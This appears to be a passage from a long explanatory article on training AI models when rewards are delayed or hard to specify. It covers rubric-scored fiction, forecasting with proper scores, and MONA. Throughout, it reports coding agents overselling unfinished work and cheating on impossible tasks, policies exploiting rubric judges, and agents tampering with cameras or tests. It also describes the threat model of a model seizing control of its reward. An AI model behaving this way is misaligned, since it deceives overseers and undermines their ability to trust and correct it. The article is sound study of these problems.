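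Some of the behaviour may have simpler causes. Opus 4.5 often stopped just before reaching the limit on how much text it could process at once. Training may have penalised long attempts, or cut them off at that limit and counted them as failures. This could explain why a model hurries to finish, but not why its report leaves out the unfinished parts.

Greenblatt also asked separate copies of the model to review the work, a simple form of scalable oversight. This helped, but the reports sometimes persuaded the reviewers too. When the model cheated, its work could look better to a reviewer while achieving less, and reviewers missed more cheating when he hadn't told them what kind to look for. He estimates that instructions and checks tailored to the problem solved about 80% of one part of it and 50% of another.

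### Poor rewards or limited ability

Unfinished work can result from a poor reward or from limited ability. Wen and colleagues could tell these causes apart because they trained models on the true answers and saw the models improve. METR's comparison can't distinguish them, since a model might write poor documentation because it can't do better or because nobody told it what the maintainers expected. Repeating the comparison after giving each model the maintainers' comments would help, because a model that then fixed the problems must have had the ability.

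Greenblatt's question about the asynchronous code is a similar check. A model that can't finish a task may still be able to report that it hasn't finished, and Opus 4.5 typically admitted this as soon as he asked. This suggests the false impression in its first report wasn't due to a lack of information. *Machine Bullshit* reached a similar conclusion about shopping chatbots.

The check would be more convincing if someone also asked about tasks the model had completed. Greenblatt noticed that asking a model to look for problems sometimes made it assume there was one, so it might report failures that hadn't happened. Limited ability may also explain part of his example. After he explicitly told the model to remove the old functions, it again did only part of the work and didn't mention the rest. Greenblatt acknowledges that in many of his examples he can't tell how much is due to each cause.

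His account is one expert's experience, and his use of the models is unusual. He often runs them unsupervised for long periods on tasks near the limit of their abilities, and he expects far fewer problems in ordinary programming with a person closely involved. He had also heard that OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, oversold its work less but was less capable on loosely specified tasks.

Anthropic's *system cards*, which report its tests of each new model, give a more favourable picture. Greenblatt quotes the card for Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, which describes it as the company's best-aligned model "on essentially every dimension we can measure". According to Greenblatt, the same card reports that the model cheated on about 20% of impossible tasks, even when clearly instructed not to, and that earlier models had similar rates. Cheating is the only way to appear successful on an impossible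 task, so this figure doesn't show how often the model cheats on ordinary work. Greenblatt had seen Opus 4.6 cheat well over half the time on some kinds of very hard task.

Both accounts can be accurate. If models mostly misbehave on tasks near the limit of their ability, each new model will misbehave less on a fixed set of tests simply because those tests are easier for it. People will meanwhile give it harder work and may see as many problems as before. Greenblatt, by contrast, moved on to different tasks at about the time Opus 4.6 came out, so he can't be sure how much of the extra cheating he saw was due to the model. A fair comparison would match task difficulty to each model's ability, have experts inspect the finished work in full, and count how often the model's report overstated what it had done.

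Greenblatt expects customers' complaints and the companies' own needs to lead to improvement where failures are easy to notice. In April 2026, he gave about a 70% chance that the problems he described would shrink greatly within a year, and about a 45% chance that they would almost disappear. Both estimates assume tasks as hard for future models as his were for the models he tested. He thought similar problems were very likely to persist on tasks where experts often disagree and where checking an answer is almost as hard as producing it. Companies could instead reward models for how such work turns out months later, but models might then learn to tamper with those results.

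## Fiction scored by rubrics

A short story is easy to read in full and judge right away, unlike a large coding task, but its qualities are hard to specify in advance. Human comparisons of stories are expensive, so trainers can instead have a language model score each story against a written rubric and use the score as the reward.

### From a checklist to a number

Rubrics come from education, where teachers use them to grade consistently. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) sorts them by how finely they divide a judgement. A holistic rubric gives one overall mark, an analytic rubric scores qualities such as plot and style separately, and an atomic rubric asks only yes-or-no questions. Yes-or-no questions work well for facts and instructions, such as whether a story mentions a lighthouse, but "Is the dialogue natural?" is harder to answer with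 a yes or no.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used such lists to train models on questions in medicine and science. For each question, a language model read a reference answer and wrote a list of criteria, which it labelled essential, important, optional or pitfall (an error to avoid). A second model, the judge, then decided which criteria an answer met. In the simplest version, c is 1 if the answer meets a criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and w is the criterion's weight:

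Reward = sum of (w × c) / sum of w

A verifiable reward is the special case with a single criterion, such as whether the final answer is correct. Gunjal and colleagues gave essential criteria a weight of 1, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Here is how two stories might score with those weights:

| Criterion | Weight | Story A | Story B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the prompt | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
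| Plot makes sense | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Believable characters | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Vivid setting | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Natural dialogue | 0.3 | Yes | No |
| Strong opening | 0.3 | Yes | No |
| **Reward** | | **0.75** | **0.68** |

Story A wins even though its plot makes no sense, because its points on smaller criteria make up for that failure. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in tasks that combine images and text. It proposes setting the whole reward to zero if an answer fails any essential criterion, which would eliminate story A. This is reasonable when one failure ruins the answer, as when a model misreads the number it was asked to find on a chart. It is riskier in fiction, because some admired stories have plots that make no sense.

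The total also doesn't show which criteria earned the points, so the policy can't learn from it when a losing story had the better dialogue. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, calculate how much information is lost when a judge compares two stories. If the judge weighs 13 criteria equally and gives one overall verdict, a difference in dialogue moves the verdict only 1/13 as much as it would if the judge looked at dialogue alone. Information grows with the square of this effect, so in a close contest the overall verdict carries about 1/169 as much information about the dialogue.

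A judge that scores each story alone must also apply the same standard throughout, so that a 7 means the same for every story. *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this requirement by having the judge look at two answers together. The judge lists the main differences between them, writes criteria for those differences, and marks each criterion from −2 to 2 depending on which answer is better and by how much. The criteria can then suit the pair. For example, pace might matter most for two thrillers but hardly at all for two ghost stories that differ mainly in atmosphere.

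### Judging stories and writing them

Motwani and colleagues tested whether language models, like people, can often recognise a gripping story without being able to write one. Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, wrote several stories for the same prompt, compared every pair and picked the story that won the most comparisons. GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, then judged the picks against single attempts. The picks won more than half the time even when Qwen3-4B had only two stories to choose from, and they won more often as the number of stories grew. A version with 8 billion parameters gained more from choosing.

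For a choice between two stories, the average gain is

Gain = average difference in quality × (judge's accuracy − 0.5)

where the accuracy gives more weight to pairs that differ more. If two stories typically differ by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the judge picks the better one 75% of the time, the gain is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. Motwani and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, a small training step on the judge's choices turns part of this gain into better first attempts.

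The formula also shows how such training can fail. If the policy's stories all become equally good, the first factor falls to zero and the policy has nothing left to learn from. The same happens if the judge can no longer tell the stories apart. If the policy learns to write stories that exploit the judge's mistakes, the judge's accuracy falls below 50% and further training makes the stories worse.

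### Adding one criterion at a time

Motwani and colleagues first trained Qwen3-4B with a fixed rubric and an absolute score for each story. The training reward climbed almost to its maximum, but the win rate against the original model did not improve consistently. Averaged over five runs, the win rate levelled off at around 55–65%. Some stories contained stray symbols or foreign text mid-sentence, which the training reward had evidently not discouraged.

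Their own method changes both the scoring and the rubric. The policy writes eight stories for a prompt. The judge, a frozen copy of the original model, compares every pair on one criterion at a time, and a story's score on that criterion is the share of the other seven stories that it beats. Training starts with one criterion, whether the story follows the prompt. Every 100 steps the trainers add another, beginning with plot and then character, until there are 13. The newest criterion gets half the weight, and the older ones share the other half equally.

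With three criteria active, character therefore counts for one half, and prompt and plot for one quarter each. Suppose a story beats six of its seven rivals on character, three on following the prompt and four on plot. Its reward is

½ × 6/7 + ¼ × 3/7 + ¼ × 4/7 = 0.68

Once all 13 criteria are active, the newest still counts for one half and each older one for only 1/24.

To decide when to add a criterion, the team trained models on single criteria for 200 steps. Performance on the chosen criterion kept improving, but overall story quality peaked at around step 100 and then declined, much like the gold score in the overoptimisation experiments. Adding the next criterion at step 100 keeps most of the benefit and avoids most of the decline. It also reduces the reward a policy can gain from tricks. For example, a policy might learn to explain every event so that its plot looks coherent, but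 it would start to lose points for this at step 400, when the trainers add "show, don't tell".

Comparing stories in pairs helps for a different reason. The training method reinforces stories that score above the average of their group of eight, so if all eight get 9 out of 10, the policy learns nothing. In pairwise comparisons the average is always one half, so the policy can't raise it by flattering the judge, and some stories normally score above it. Pairwise comparison doesn't help with a flaw that all eight stories share, because none of them can beat the others by avoiding it.

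The training target also stops changing once there are no more criteria to add. Motwani and colleagues trained for 1,300 steps, 100 for each criterion. The model was still improving after step 1,000, but they didn't test what happens if training continues without new criteria.

### What the win rates show

Three professional annotators then compared 500 stories from the trained model with 500 from the original, without knowing which was which. They preferred the trained model's story 70.5% of the time. Any two annotators agreed on 77% to 85% of the pairs. If two people each picked the trained model's story at random 70.5% of the time, they would agree on about 58%. The annotators therefore shared some taste, but far from completely.

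The comparisons by GPT-5.2 help show which part of the method mattered. The table gives win rates against the original model on two creative writing tests.

| Rubric | Scoring | FictionBench | Creative Writing v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Absolute | 57.5% | 61.1% |
| Growing | Absolute | 55.7% | 61.4% |
| Fixed | Pairwise | 69.6% | 68.2% |
| Growing | Pairwise | 73.9% | 69.3% |

Most of the improvement came from pairwise scoring. The growing rubric added about four points on one test and one point on the other. Those gains could easily be chance, since a FictionBench run uses only 40 pairs of stories. When the team put the criteria in three random orders, win rates ranged from 74% to 81% on FictionBench and from 51% to 72% on the other test. But the growing rubric had a much higher Elo rating on Creative Writing v3 (1,577 to 1,195), so how much it seems to help depends on the measure.

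The size of the improvement also depends on the judge. Claude 4.5 Opus preferred the trained model's stories only 59.2% of the time. When it graded stories separately, it scored the trained model's slightly lower than the original model's (40.0 against 40.8).

Beating Qwen3-4B is a modest achievement, because the trained model still lost 60% of its comparisons with the untrained 8-billion-parameter version and 72% of those with the 14-billion version. The method worked at least as well on larger models, up to 14 billion parameters, but commercial models are much larger. The annotators compared the trained model only with its starting point, so their verdicts don't show how its stories would fare against a professional writer's.

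Training needed no human ratings, but people still had to specify the rubric. Its criteria resemble the advice in a writing course, such as using sensory detail and avoiding moralising conclusions. A fable that ends with a moral would lose points however good it was. Motwani and colleagues suggest deriving criteria automatically from people's preferences. This might capture qualities nobody thought to list, but it could also bring back the errors that reward models make when they learn from preferences.

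These verdicts also don't show whether a story has lasting worth. Annotators each judged 500 pairs in a row, choosing the better story in each pair. People value some fiction because they remember it years later or notice more on a second reading, and a comparison made immediately after reading can't measure either. Some of fiction's value is therefore delayed, although the table in the first section places fiction among the tasks whose value shows at once.

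### One good story or many different ones

A reader comparing two stories can judge which is better but can't tell whether the writer has used the same idea many times before. Training on such comparisons can therefore reduce variety even if every judgment is correct.

Suppose a model gives half its stories a twist ending, and readers prefer the version with the twist 60% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a twist adds ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 to a story's reward. The policy that maximizes the standard RLHF objective multiplies each reply's original probability by exp(r/β), where r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty for departing from the original model, and rescales the results to add up to one. With β = 1, it writes a twist 60% of the time, which matches readers' preferences. With β = 0.1, it writes one 98% of the time, and without the penalty it always does. The 40%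 of readers who prefer the other ending then never get it, and even the majority may tire of twists.

A large penalty preserves variety but limits what the policy can learn. Motwani and colleagues normally trained without one. When they added one, the win rate on FictionBench fell from 73.9% to 50.5%, so the stories were no better than the original model's.

They measured variety mainly by *entropy*, which is high when a model's next word is hard to predict. Earlier researchers had found that reinforcement learning tends to make outputs less varied. Here, entropy fell by 27% with the fixed rubric but by only 7% with the full method. With pairwise scoring but no growing rubric, it fell by 17% within 300 steps, so pairwise scoring alone did not prevent the loss. These entropy results are better evidence for adding criteria gradually than the win rates are. A separate score for repeated phrases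 rose from 11.5 to 13.6 with the fixed rubric but fell to 7.5 with the full method.

Both measures concern wording, so a model could score well on them by describing the same lonely lighthouse keeper in fresh words every time. The rubric's last criterion covers originality, but the judge sees only two stories at once, both written for the same prompt by the same policy. It can pick the more unusual one without detecting that the policy has put a lighthouse keeper in its last 50 stories. Detecting that would require reading many stories together and counting the different plots and characters. A reward for variety could then compare each story with the policy's earlier work as well as with its seven rivals.

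Motwani and colleagues tried a bonus for stories whose internal representation in the model differed from those of the other stories in the group. On its own, the bonus lowered the FictionBench win rate to 60.0%. Some drop is unsurprising, because the most unusual story in a group is often not the best. Whether the bonus was worth the lower win rate depends on how much readers value variety, which a win rate doesn't measure.

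### Where rubrics work better

Rubrics are more useful for health questions than for fiction, because many of the criteria are matters of fact. Gunjal and colleagues tested their method on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with criteria written by doctors. A model trained on a judge's plain ratings from 1 to 10 scored 23.9%. Giving the judge a reference answer raised this to 31.7%, and a rubric based on reference answers raised it to 35.9%. Rubrics written by people did about as well (34.8%).

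On HealthBench, Motwani and colleagues' growing rubric raised the model's score by 13.4% with absolute scoring and by 14.6% with pairwise scoring, so comparing answers in pairs added little. A fixed rubric raised it by 8.3%. They think this is because a judge can check whether an answer lists a drug's side effects without seeing a second answer, whereas a plot's quality is easier to judge by comparison.

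However, HealthBench itself scores answers with rubrics, so a model may do well on it by learning what rubrics reward. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) checked for this with three leading models as judges. The judges preferred the trained model's medical answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% without it. Training had made the answers more complete, but also less accurate, less relevant and much longer.

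This happened even though the training judge was strong and rarely misapplied the criteria. With a weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, the policy also exploited plain grading errors. Of the medical criteria for which GPT-4o-mini newly gave credit, the share that all three leading models rejected rose from 39% at the start of training to 65% by the end. A common error was to accept an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion. Gunjal and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini as their judge, so some of the reward their models earned in training may have come from such errors.

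AI judges preferred the original answers, but doctors might disagree, because the team had checked the judges against human experts only on individual criteria. The judges might still be right, given how the rubrics were weighted. About 90% of the weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% was for being correct or leaving something out. A long answer that mentions everything on such a rubric will score well even if some of it is wrong.

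Someone has to anticipate a model's errors before adding more criteria to catch them. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the pitfalls from their rubrics, the trained model's score stayed at 37.2%. They suspect that the language model that wrote the pitfalls had not predicted the mistakes the trained model would make.

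## Forecasts scored when the event is known

A forecast can be scored without a rubric that lists in advance what makes a story or an answer good. If a model gives a 70% chance that a central bank will cut interest rates in March, the bank's decision is enough to score the forecast, and nobody has to judge whether it sounded wise. The reward is therefore delayed but not hard to specify, because the score is exact once the outcome is known.

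### A score that rewards honesty

The most common score is the *Brier score*, which dates from a 1950 article in a weather journal:

Brier score = (p − y)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. If the true chance of the event is q, the average score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

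The first term on the right depends only on how uncertain the event is. The forecaster controls only the second term, which is zero when p = q. If the true chance is 0.6, the average penalty is 0.24 for a forecast of 0.6, 0.28 for a forecast of 0.8, and 0.40 for a forecast of 1.

A score is *strictly proper* if only reporting the true probability gives the best average result. The plain distance between p and y is not strictly proper. If the true probability is 0.6, reporting 0.6 gives an average penalty of 0.48, while reporting 1 gives only 0.40, so a model trained on this score would learn to exaggerate. Counting how often the outcome forecast as likelier happened is not strictly proper either, because it treats forecasts of 51% and 99% alike. The logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, is strictly proper, and its penalty for being confidently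 wrong has no limit.

The shopping chatbots earned higher ratings by making customers too hopeful. Under a strictly proper score, a model that overstates its confidence loses reward on average.

### How training avoids the wait

If each of the thousand updates in the first section had to wait six months for an outcome, training would take 500 years. Trainers avoid this delay by asking about events that have already happened but are not covered in the model's training text. If that text ends in July 2024, they can give the model news from August 2024, ask it to forecast an event in December, and score the answer immediately.

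Old records of advice don't allow this, because they have no results for advice that nobody gave. With forecasts, the bank would have made the same decision whatever the model predicted, so one recorded outcome can score every possible forecast, including those from later versions of the model. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) describes such outcomes as independent of the model.

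An earlier study, *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on events. For each question, the team picked a random date while betting was open and gave the model news headlines from before that date. The model wrote its reasoning and a probability, and its reward was the negative Brier score. The team presented the questions in date order and used each only once, because the model would already have learned the answers by a second pass. They later added 100,000 questions that a language model had generated from sources such as news articles.

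A strictly proper reward did not guarantee honest forecasts, because a common training method distorted it. Like the fiction training, GRPO reinforces whatever scores above its group's average, in this case the average for a group of forecasts on the same question. The standard version also divides each forecast's difference from that average by the spread of scores in the group. Suppose an event has an 80% chance and the model's forecasts are all close to that. Raising a forecast from 0.80 to 0.81 improves its score by 0.0039 if the event happens and worsens it by 0.0161 if it doesn't. The loss is about four times as large but a quarter as frequent, so the two roughly cancel. Dividing by the spread makes the gain and loss the same size, so training pushes the forecasts upward because the gain is four times as frequent.

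Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) worked out in *AlphaBet* that, for large groups, such training pulls forecasts towards a particular target. To calculate it, each outcome's true probability is divided by the spread of scores under that outcome, and the results are rescaled to add up to one. In the example, the target is 94%, but it rises further as forecasts approach that figure.

The 2025 experiments showed the same drift. With standard GRPO, 39.3% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% without the division. The model trained without the division sometimes wrote gibberish or switched into Chinese, so the team penalized both. In Ye and colleagues' tests, the division worsened the probabilities but hardly changed how often the model's top choice was right, so a developer who counted only correct answers would have missed the problem.

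### What the training achieved

*Future-as-Label* used the logarithmic score to train a 32-billion-parameter model on 5,120 questions generated from news. A separate model looked up the outcomes without seeing the forecasts, so its mistakes added noise, but the forecaster could not raise its score by appealing to it. In Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues' *Do Your Own Research* (2026), the model searched for its own evidence during training, and filters were meant to remove anything published after the forecast date.

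The table includes *calibration error*, the typical gap between stated probabilities and how often the events happened. If events that a model gives an 80% chance happen 60% of the time, the gap is 20 percentage points, or 0.20.

| | Brier score, before → after | Calibration error, before → after | Brier score of others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues, 2025 | 0.215 → 0.190 | 0.089 → 0.062 | OpenAI's o1: 0.202; market: 0.151 |
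| Turtel and colleagues, 2026 | 0.247 → 0.179 | 0.218 → 0.104 | A model seven times larger: 0.211 |
| Afifi and colleagues | not given → 0.254 | 0.185 → 0.128 | Claude Opus 4.5: 0.256; market: 0.189 |

Scores are comparable only within a row, because some sets of questions are harder than others. The 0.190 in the first row combines seven forecasts per question.

Afifi and colleagues say their model beat the leading models they tested, but a lead of 0.002 on 265 questions could easily be chance. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.250, slightly better than either model. The questions were hard because the team kept only those with a market price between 10% and 90%, but the market's score shows that they were somewhat predictable. The improvement in calibration is more convincing, though calibration alone can mislead. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel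 and colleagues (2025) imagine a forecaster who gives each of 100 cardinals a 1% chance of becoming pope. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated but useless, because they don't distinguish likely candidates from unlikely ones.

Training seems to work better when the model has better evidence. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, from March 2026, reports on a model that the forecasting company Mantic trained on about 10,000 questions. On a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100, training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the best general models. Without Mantic's research and forecasting tools, training added three points instead of seven.

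Ye and colleagues had their model research each of 1,028 events on several dates before the outcome. Its Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626. They used a version of the score for questions with several options, on which spreading the probability evenly scores 0.771. They found that the model had become better at finding evidence and at turning it into probabilities.

*FutureWorld* (2026) trains a model to forecast events that are still open and waits to reward it until they resolve. The model's forecasts improved over eight consecutive days of training. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) proposes using the market price as a stand-in for the true probability when trainers avoid using the real outcome. This gives a less noisy signal, but it makes the reward depend on human opinion again and rewards the model for copying the market's mistakes.

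### Markets, tournaments and human experts

In both studies in the table that compared a trained model with the market, the market was more accurate. A less accurate model's forecasts can still contain information that the market price lacks, and in a simulation of one-share bets the 2025 model made $52, compared with $39 for o1. When Afifi and colleagues showed models the market price, all the models' forecasts moved close to it and none was reliably more accurate.

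AI forecasters have since caught up with many people. In February 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) announced that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027. On 5 September, AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the platform's seasonal Metaculus Cup, the first time an AI had won, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The human entrants were not necessarily the world's best, and the questions covered only about four months.

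The comparison with *superforecasters*, people with an exceptional record of accuracy, is less settled. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts came from a single exercise in 2024, while the AI systems kept improving. The institute plans a new round with superforecasters this autumn.

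Some ForecastBench questions come with the current market price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that no forecaster on the benchmark, human or AI, had beaten that price after a correction for testing 527 of them. Some AI developers report large profits from betting, including one who turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months, but people who lose money are less likely to make the news.

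These contests provide little evidence about training on outcomes. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* explains that most competing systems are general models inside a program that guides their research. Mantic beat the Metaculus community's combined forecast in autumn 2025, before it had trained any model on forecasting.

### Leaks and selected questions

Training on past events works only if the model can't find out what happened. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, which won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024, and limited the results to earlier months. One result was dated January but mentioned the prize. Even correctly dated pages can hint at later events, because today's search engines rank old pages using what later became important. A search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 displayed the city's virology institute prominently.

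The model's own memory can also leak answers, since developers' stated cutoff dates are unreliable. Instructing a model to ignore information about later events doesn't work, according to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), because models can't reliably identify when they learned something. A leak inflates the score in a test, and in training it also rewards the model for finding and trusting leaked answers, which is useless when the future is unknown. The 2025 study used another model to look for leaked news, but only in its test questions.

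The choice of questions can also reveal answers. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if trainers used the question in 2025 because it had already resolved, the answer had to be no. Similarly, if a question about whether something will happen before 2036 has already resolved, the answer is usually yes. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of one well-known set of questions had resolved early in this way, and that at least 10% of another set was trivial to forecast for a similar reason. Trainers can avoid the problem by using only questions whose deadline has passed, as Turtel and colleagues did for their 2025 test set.

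### Few independent events and short horizons

A thousand questions may contain far less information than their number suggests if many of them depend on the same event. If 100 questions all resolve "yes" when one party wins an election and "no" otherwise, and each party has an even chance, an honest forecaster answers 50% on every question and scores 0.25. A gambler who is certain of one party has an even chance of scoring 0, which is perfect, or 1. A model trained on these questions would be rewarded for confidently predicting the winner and would learn little about forecasting. Asking about the same event on several dates, as Ye and colleagues did, adds training examples but not independent outcomes.

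An exact score on a single forecast can still reward poor reasoning. Afifi and colleagues give an example in which their trained model forecast whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of June 2026. The forecast date was 11 June 2026, but the model searched for Trump's 2024 campaign positions and reasoned about what he would do if elected. It answered 20%, no meeting took place, and it scored an excellent 0.04. In training, the same answer would have earned 0.96 out of a possible 1. Such luck averages out over enough independent questions, but the supply of those questions is limited.

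The supply of questions with known answers is smallest for distant events. Afifi and colleagues used horizons of 7 to 90 days, and *Future-as-Label* used questions about events days or weeks ahead. To train on ten-year forecasts today, developers would need a model that knew nothing after October 2016 and questions that someone could reasonably have asked then. Many of the answers would depend on the same few surprises, such as the pandemic.

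New long-range forecasts take years to score. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute gathered predictions from 169 people about long-term risks to humanity. Its follow-up report, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, could score them on only 38 near-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Training on short-range questions may help with long-range ones, but this uses short-range accuracy as a surrogate for long-range accuracy, and nobody has the data to check whether it is a good one.

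### The option nobody took

Forecasts seldom change the events they describe, but people adopt a strategy or policy to change something. If a firm cuts its prices and sales rise, the record doesn't show what sales would have been at the old prices. This missing result is called the *counterfactual*. Without it, trainers can't use the same past event to score a different strategy, so they have to run a new trial for each strategy and wait again for the result.

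One substitute is a pair of conditional forecasts, one for sales if the firm cuts prices and one for sales if it doesn't. Only the forecast for the option the firm chooses is scored. Even if both forecasts are perfect, the firm can make the wrong choice by following them because, as Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* points out, whatever leads people to choose an option may also affect the result.

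Suppose demand is equally likely to be weak or strong, and firms usually cut prices when it is weak:

| Demand | Chance that the firm cuts prices | Chance of good sales with a cut | Chance of good sales without a cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 80% | 30% | 20% |
| Strong | 20% | 80% | 70% |

Cutting prices raises the chance of good sales by ten points, from 20% to 30% when demand is weak and from 70% to 80% when it is strong. But 80% of firms that cut prices face weak demand, so their overall chance of good sales is 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 80% = 40%. Only 20% of firms that don't cut prices face weak demand, so their overall chance is 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 70% = 60%. A forecaster who knows whether a firm cut prices, but not the state of demand, gets the best expected Brier score by reporting 40% and 60%. A manager who chose a price based on these forecasts would keep prices high, which lowers the chance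 of good sales.

The manager could compare firms facing the same demand, or a large chain could cut prices in randomly chosen shops. Neither method helps much with a decision that a government makes once, for reasons nobody fully recorded. AI forecasters could consider many more combinations of circumstances than people can, and at least one company is already trying this, but no study has shown how well it works.

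The Forecasting Research Institute is testing AI forecasts of cause and effect in Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and see exactly what would have happened, though only within the game. About a year earlier, the institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Good results in forecasting tournaments may therefore not carry over even to conditional questions, which are simpler than questions about cause and effect.

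## Approving plans in advance instead of rewarding outcomes

Unlike a forecaster, an agent that runs a project for six months can often influence the result it is scored on. If its reward is the customer's rating at the end, it might get a good rating by doing good work, by hiding what went wrong, or by keeping the customer away from anyone who would notice the problems. Training reinforces whichever of these gets the highest rating.

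### Why late rewards invite tampering

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, divides reward hacking into two kinds. In *single-step* hacking, one undesired action earns a high reward, as when a chatbot flatters a user. *Multi-step* hacking needs at least two actions, none of which is enough alone. For example, an agent might switch off a slow quality check in March and deliver shoddy work in June. The change in March looks like routine maintenance, and in June no check reports a fault. Someone who reviews each action separately may approve both.

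Scoring the work later doesn't necessarily solve this. If a company scores a project after six months, a trick that customers discover in the eighth month still earns full reward. Scoring after a year would catch that trick, but training would then favour tricks that stay hidden for more than a year.

Greenblatt takes the argument further in the Redwood Research post on coding agents that oversell their work. He thinks models could learn to pursue apparent success over longer and longer periods. This could include lasting tampering with rewards that people assign in hindsight. An appendix, written mostly by Alex Mallen, explains why companies might encourage this. Training on customers' real projects is an obvious way to stop models from skipping the hard parts, but the reward would then also depend on whether anyone ever caught a trick, so models could learn which tricks go unnoticed. A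 capable enough model might eventually find that the most reliable way to secure its reward was to take control from the people who assign it.

Greenblatt attaches many caveats to this forecast, but the early part of the argument assumes only that some tricks go undetected past the scoring date and that the model sometimes finds them during training.

### Scoring each step by how promising it looks

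Farquhar and colleagues propose *Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval* (MONA), where "myopic" means short-sighted. After each step, the agent receives its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how much the step will help the task succeed. The overseer can be a person, a group or another model. Training adjusts each step using only these two numbers, so a reward that arrives later has no effect on earlier steps.

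| | What training maximises when the agent chooses action a in state s |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | r(s, a) + expected value of [γ × next reward + γ² × the reward after that + …] |
| MONA | r(s, a) + approval(s, a) |

Here r is the immediate reward, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Ordinary training accounts for the future through the rewards the agent goes on to earn, by whatever means, while MONA uses what the overseer expects to happen.

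One of the team's test environments, a small grid called Camera Dropbox, shows the difference. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per move. People want only one box in the hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. But the agent can block the camera's view with one box and then get both boxes into the hole.

Suppose the direct route takes 5 moves and the trick takes 15. The direct route earns 1 − 0.05 = 0.95 and the trick earns 2 − 0.15 = 1.85, so ordinary training favours the trick. Now suppose an overseer rates each move by what the agent could still earn by delivering one box properly. A move along the direct route leaves 4 more moves and scores −0.01 + 0.96 = 0.95. A move towards blocking the camera leaves, say, 6 more moves and scores −0.01 + 0.94 = 0.93. MONA therefore favours the direct route, even though the overseer does not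 know about the trick and sees the move towards the camera only as a detour.

The paper proves a general version of this. When a MONA agent chooses an action, it can gain by influencing its current state, its immediate reward and the overseer's approval, but not by influencing any later state or reward. An agent under ordinary training can gain by influencing later states and rewards. David Lindner, one of the researchers, said in an interview on AXRP that a MONA agent still has an incentive to win approval by bad means within a single step. MONA removes the incentive to set something up now for a later gain, such as tampering with its own reward signal.

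RLHF for a simple chatbot resembles MONA because the reward depends only on the rater's opinion of a single reply. The two approaches differ when an agent takes many steps and developers must decide whether the final result should influence how its early actions are trained.

### Tests, loans and a blocked camera

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three environments, giving both methods the same rewards. Two of the environments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from 2024, and had only two steps.

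In the first, the model read a programming problem, wrote ten tests for it and then wrote a program. Another model scored the tests for being valid and correct, but not for covering the whole problem. The program's reward was mainly the share of the model's own tests that it passed. (Because Gemini was already good at such problems, the team told it to act as a bad programmer, which left training something to improve.)

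After about 500 rounds of ordinary training, the model wrote the same trivial test ten times. Asked for a program that sorts a list, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order, and then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The model trained with MONA wrote a program that sorted the list. It earned less of the measured reward than the ordinarily trained model, but its programs did better on high-quality tests that neither method had used in training.

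MONA's rewards did not favour varied tests, though. The model had presumably been writing reasonably varied ones from the start, and MONA did not discourage them. As with the teachers' flat salary, the method works only if good habits are already there.

In the loan environment, the model summarised a loan application, then decided from the summary alone whether to accept it. Another model penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality. The team had invented the data so that the rewarded decision matched the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time and their nationality every time, which made nationality a hidden shortcut. A right answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

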